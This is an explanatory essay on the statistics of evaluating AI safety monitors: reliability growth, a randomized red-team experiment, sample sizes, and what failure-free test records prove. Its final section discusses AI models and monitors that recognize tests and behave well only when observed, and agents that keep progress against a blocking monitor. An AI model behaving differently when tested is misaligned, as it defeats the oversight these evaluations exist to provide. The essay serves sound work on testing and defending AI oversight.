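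The model also makes a prediction that could prove false. If b stays at 0.58, the next doubling of time should again multiply the total by 1.5, giving 45 misses by hour 4,000. If the total is 70 instead, the trend has not continued.

However, two counts are thin evidence of any trend. The copy missed 20 attacks in the first thousand hours and 10 in the second, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time even if its true rate had never changed. The evidence for the apparent decline is weaker still, because a split at least as uneven as 20 and 25 would occur about 55% of the time. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives a better method that uses the time of every failure. In its example, a system fails ten times in 1,500 hours and b is about 0.48. By the end, the estimated average time between failures is 310 hours, but the 80% confidence interval is 158 to 549 hours.

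NIST's typical range for industrial improvement tests corresponds to values of b between 0.4 and 0.7. The company's 0.58 is within that range, so it is an ordinary result of testing and repair, which engineers were achieving long before the term "antifragility" was applied to it.

The curve also doesn't show that stress caused the improvement. Growth models generally assume that nothing except the repairs changes between tests. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test in the cold, repair, and then test in the heat. It may fail more often in the second test even though it has fewer faults. The reverse could happen to the company if its red team ran out of ideas. The monitor would miss fewer attacks because the attacks had become easier, and b would fall below 1 even if no repair had worked.

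Improvement also slows as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command and control system through 130 failures. Between the 40th and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later repairs bring smaller gains. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it might be than the old one.

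### Two illusions of improvement

Regression to the mean can make a useless programme look effective. Suppose the company runs 100 copies of its monitor, all with a true miss rate of 10%, and tests each on 100 harmful sessions. By chance, the worst ten copies miss about 15% on average. The company puts those ten through a month of attacks from which the engineers learn nothing. On the next test they miss about 10%, as they would have without the attacks, and the company reports that stress cut misses by a third.

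Managers are especially likely to make this mistake because they tend to order extra testing after a bad quarter. They can avoid it by attacking a random selection of the ten worst copies. If the rest of the ten improve just as much, the attacks had no effect.

Survivorship bias arises when an analysis leaves out the failures. Suppose the company attacks 20 copies of the monitor, and engineers abandon five of them because the repairs go so badly. The remaining 15 miss 6% of harmful sessions, which looks much better than the usual 10%. But the abandoned copies were missing 30%, so the programme raised the average across all 20 to 12%. An honest analysis has to count every copy that entered the programme.

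### A randomized experiment on the monitor

A fair experiment would compare monitors that differ only in how much stress they received. Suppose the invented company now runs 54 copies of its monitor, one for each large customer.

1. The company sorts the copies into 18 sets of three with similar workloads and miss rates. Within each set, it randomly assigns one copy to no attacks, one to low stress (five attackers a month) and one to high stress (15 attackers a month). The attackers work on isolated duplicates, so no customer is at risk.
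2. For six months, every copy gets the same number of engineering hours and the same underlying model. Engineers in the group without attacks spend their hours reviewing code and reading about known weaknesses. The groups do not share what they find.
3. Outside testers, who do not know which copy is in which group, then give each copy 50 harmful sessions of kinds that no group has faced. They mix in harmless sessions, because a monitor that raises an alarm every time would otherwise get a perfect score.
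4. The company reports the results for all 54 copies, including any that broke down.

All the groups need equal engineering effort. Otherwise, the attacked copies might improve just because more people worked on them. If the group without attacks improves as much as the others, reading code was as good a use of those hours as repairing what attackers find.

The experiment might produce these miss rates:

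| Group | Kinds of attack used in the exercises | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No stress | 10% | 10% |
| Low stress | 4% | 5% |
| High stress | 2% | 11% |

The results on the held-out attacks suggest that the high-stress teams were so busy patching individual weaknesses that they learned nothing general. Someone who looked only at the middle column would miss this and conclude that more stress is better. The company had claimed a benefit for 5 to 15 attackers, so the claim fails at the top of its range. The company could now make a narrower claim about five attackers, but it would have to test it with new attacks, since it chose the new range after seeing these results.

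### How many cases the experiment needs

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. For two groups with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of harmful cases per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and using 0.84 gives a power of 80%. For a fall from 10% to 5%, n is about 430. If the company compares both low stress and high stress with no stress, and splits the 5% between the two comparisons, n rises to about 520.

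This evidence would be far stronger than a falling miss rate alone. If stress halves the miss rate, the experiment has an 80% chance of showing a significant improvement. If stress does nothing, that chance is 2.5%, because half of the false positives would show a worsening instead. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance beforehand should move to about 97% after seeing a significant improvement, compared with 53% in the earlier example.

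The formula assumes that every case is independent, which is rarely true. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction for cases that come in similar groups:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases that go to the same copy of the monitor, which is 50 in the experiment, and ρ is the correlation between them. The cases may be correlated because one careless repair could affect many of them. With a correlation of just 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so each group needs about 855 cases instead of 430. The 18 copies with 50 cases each provide 900.

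More cases cannot make up for too few copies of the monitor. At the same correlation, the company would need at least nine copies per group even if it gave each one an unlimited number of cases. With one copy per group, it could not tell whether stress had helped or one team of engineers was better.

Similar attacks cause the same problem. If the testers write 432 cases as 25 variations on each of about 17 ideas, and the correlation between results within each idea is 0.1, the cases carry about as much information as 127 independent ones.

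A small experiment that finds no difference does not show that the claim is false, because it might easily have missed a real difference. The company should therefore state the smallest improvement it is claiming. Suppose it claims that stress lowers the monitors' miss rate by at least five percentage points. In a test with 432 independent cases per group, the unstressed monitors miss 10% and the stressed ones miss 9%. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −3 to +4.9 points, which narrowly rules out the claimed five points, though stress might still help a little.

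The number of cases needed to detect an improvement rises steeply as failures become rarer. Kaur calculates that researchers need 4,670 cases per group to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight widely used AI test suites Kaur examined had an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the largest contained 2,100 items.

Such comparisons are nearly useless for measuring the left tail. Suppose high stress doubles the chance of a catastrophic miss from 1 in 10,000 cases to 2 in 10,000. The company would need about 235,000 independent cases per group to detect the increase with 80% power. The experiment can therefore be large enough to show that ordinary misses have halved but too small to show whether catastrophic ones have doubled.

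### What a record without failures proves

The company could try to show that catastrophic failures are rare in absolute terms instead of comparing groups. Suppose it runs 30,000 independent trials and sees no catastrophic failures. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^30,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 10,000, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. When no failures are seen, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

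At the company's 10,000 sessions a week, that limit still allows an average of one catastrophe a week.

Littlewood and Strigini reached an even starker result for someone who starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance that the program will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After three weeks without a catastrophe, the chance of three more is 50%, and the chance of a year without one is about 5%. Regulators commonly require airliner equipment to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By this formula, engineers would need a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of a billion more.

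Few engineers start with no opinion, and knowledge of the design can justify more confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini show how strong that prior belief would have to be. If engineers can test for only 1,000 hours and want to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, they must have practically believed it would run that long before they started testing.

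Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that judges the results does so correctly. If the company uses an AI judge that overlooks half of all catastrophic actions, the same 30,000 clean trials support an upper bound of only about 1 in 5,000 on the rate of such actions.

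Tests are much more useful for common harms because far fewer trials can rule them out, and Kaur objects to critics who call safety benchmarks worthless. A company should report the limit its test supports. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes rules for evaluating AI systems, does this. Its evaluation produced no false positives in 20 trials, which still allows a rate of up to 13.9%. It could report a pass because it had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand. Readers may think 20% is far too generous, but they can see what standard the evaluation had to meet.

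Skilled attackers can provide more information per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe monitors and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break the company's monitor, the odds that the monitor is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of safe monitors, the same failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur therefore recommends first trying a red team on a system with a known weakness. Kaur also warns that a hundred attempts in one campaign, each building on the last, count as one trial.

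How much a clean record proves also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps. Testers let an AI agent try each step ten times, and it fails every time. They want to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The record supports that conclusion over a series of up to 185 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. A company could therefore get much more assurance from the same test by wiping an agent's progress whenever the monitor blocks it. The result assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, which the test cannot check.

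Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then uses the most dangerous queries to forecast harmful responses over billions of queries. This could warn a developer of failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size. The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, which is reasonable for ordinary customers but not for attackers trying new kinds of queries.

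### When the system recognizes the test

All these calculations assume that systems behave the same way in tests and in use, and recent AI models give developers reason to doubt this. Kaur points out that a model that recognizes a test may follow a single strategy throughout. In that case, developers might learn little more from the 30,000 clean trials than from one, because the same strategy of behaving well produced every result.

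Test awareness could also distort the randomized experiment. If the agents recognize the planted tasks and behave well, the testers will have too few harmful sessions to measure any difference between the groups. They can avoid this by using recordings of harmful sessions, since a recorded agent cannot change its behaviour. But the monitor is an AI system too, and copies that have faced months of attacks may have learned to recognize tests and examine them more closely than real sessions. The high-stress group would have had the most practice at this. The testers could check by giving each monitor the same harmful sessions in two forms, one with typical signs of a test and one without. If the high-stress monitors do better than the others only on the first form, they have learned to recognize tests, and the claim that they gained from experience fails.

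Outsiders can rarely repeat tests like these. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that safety claims become harder to reproduce as their consequences grow. Kaur recommends registering decision criteria in advance and letting independent bodies keep the held-out tests. A company could give its six entries to an outside auditor before the first attack, so that it cannot change them later. The auditor would need to write new attacks for each round, because the old attacks are no longer held out once engineers have used the results to repair the monitor.
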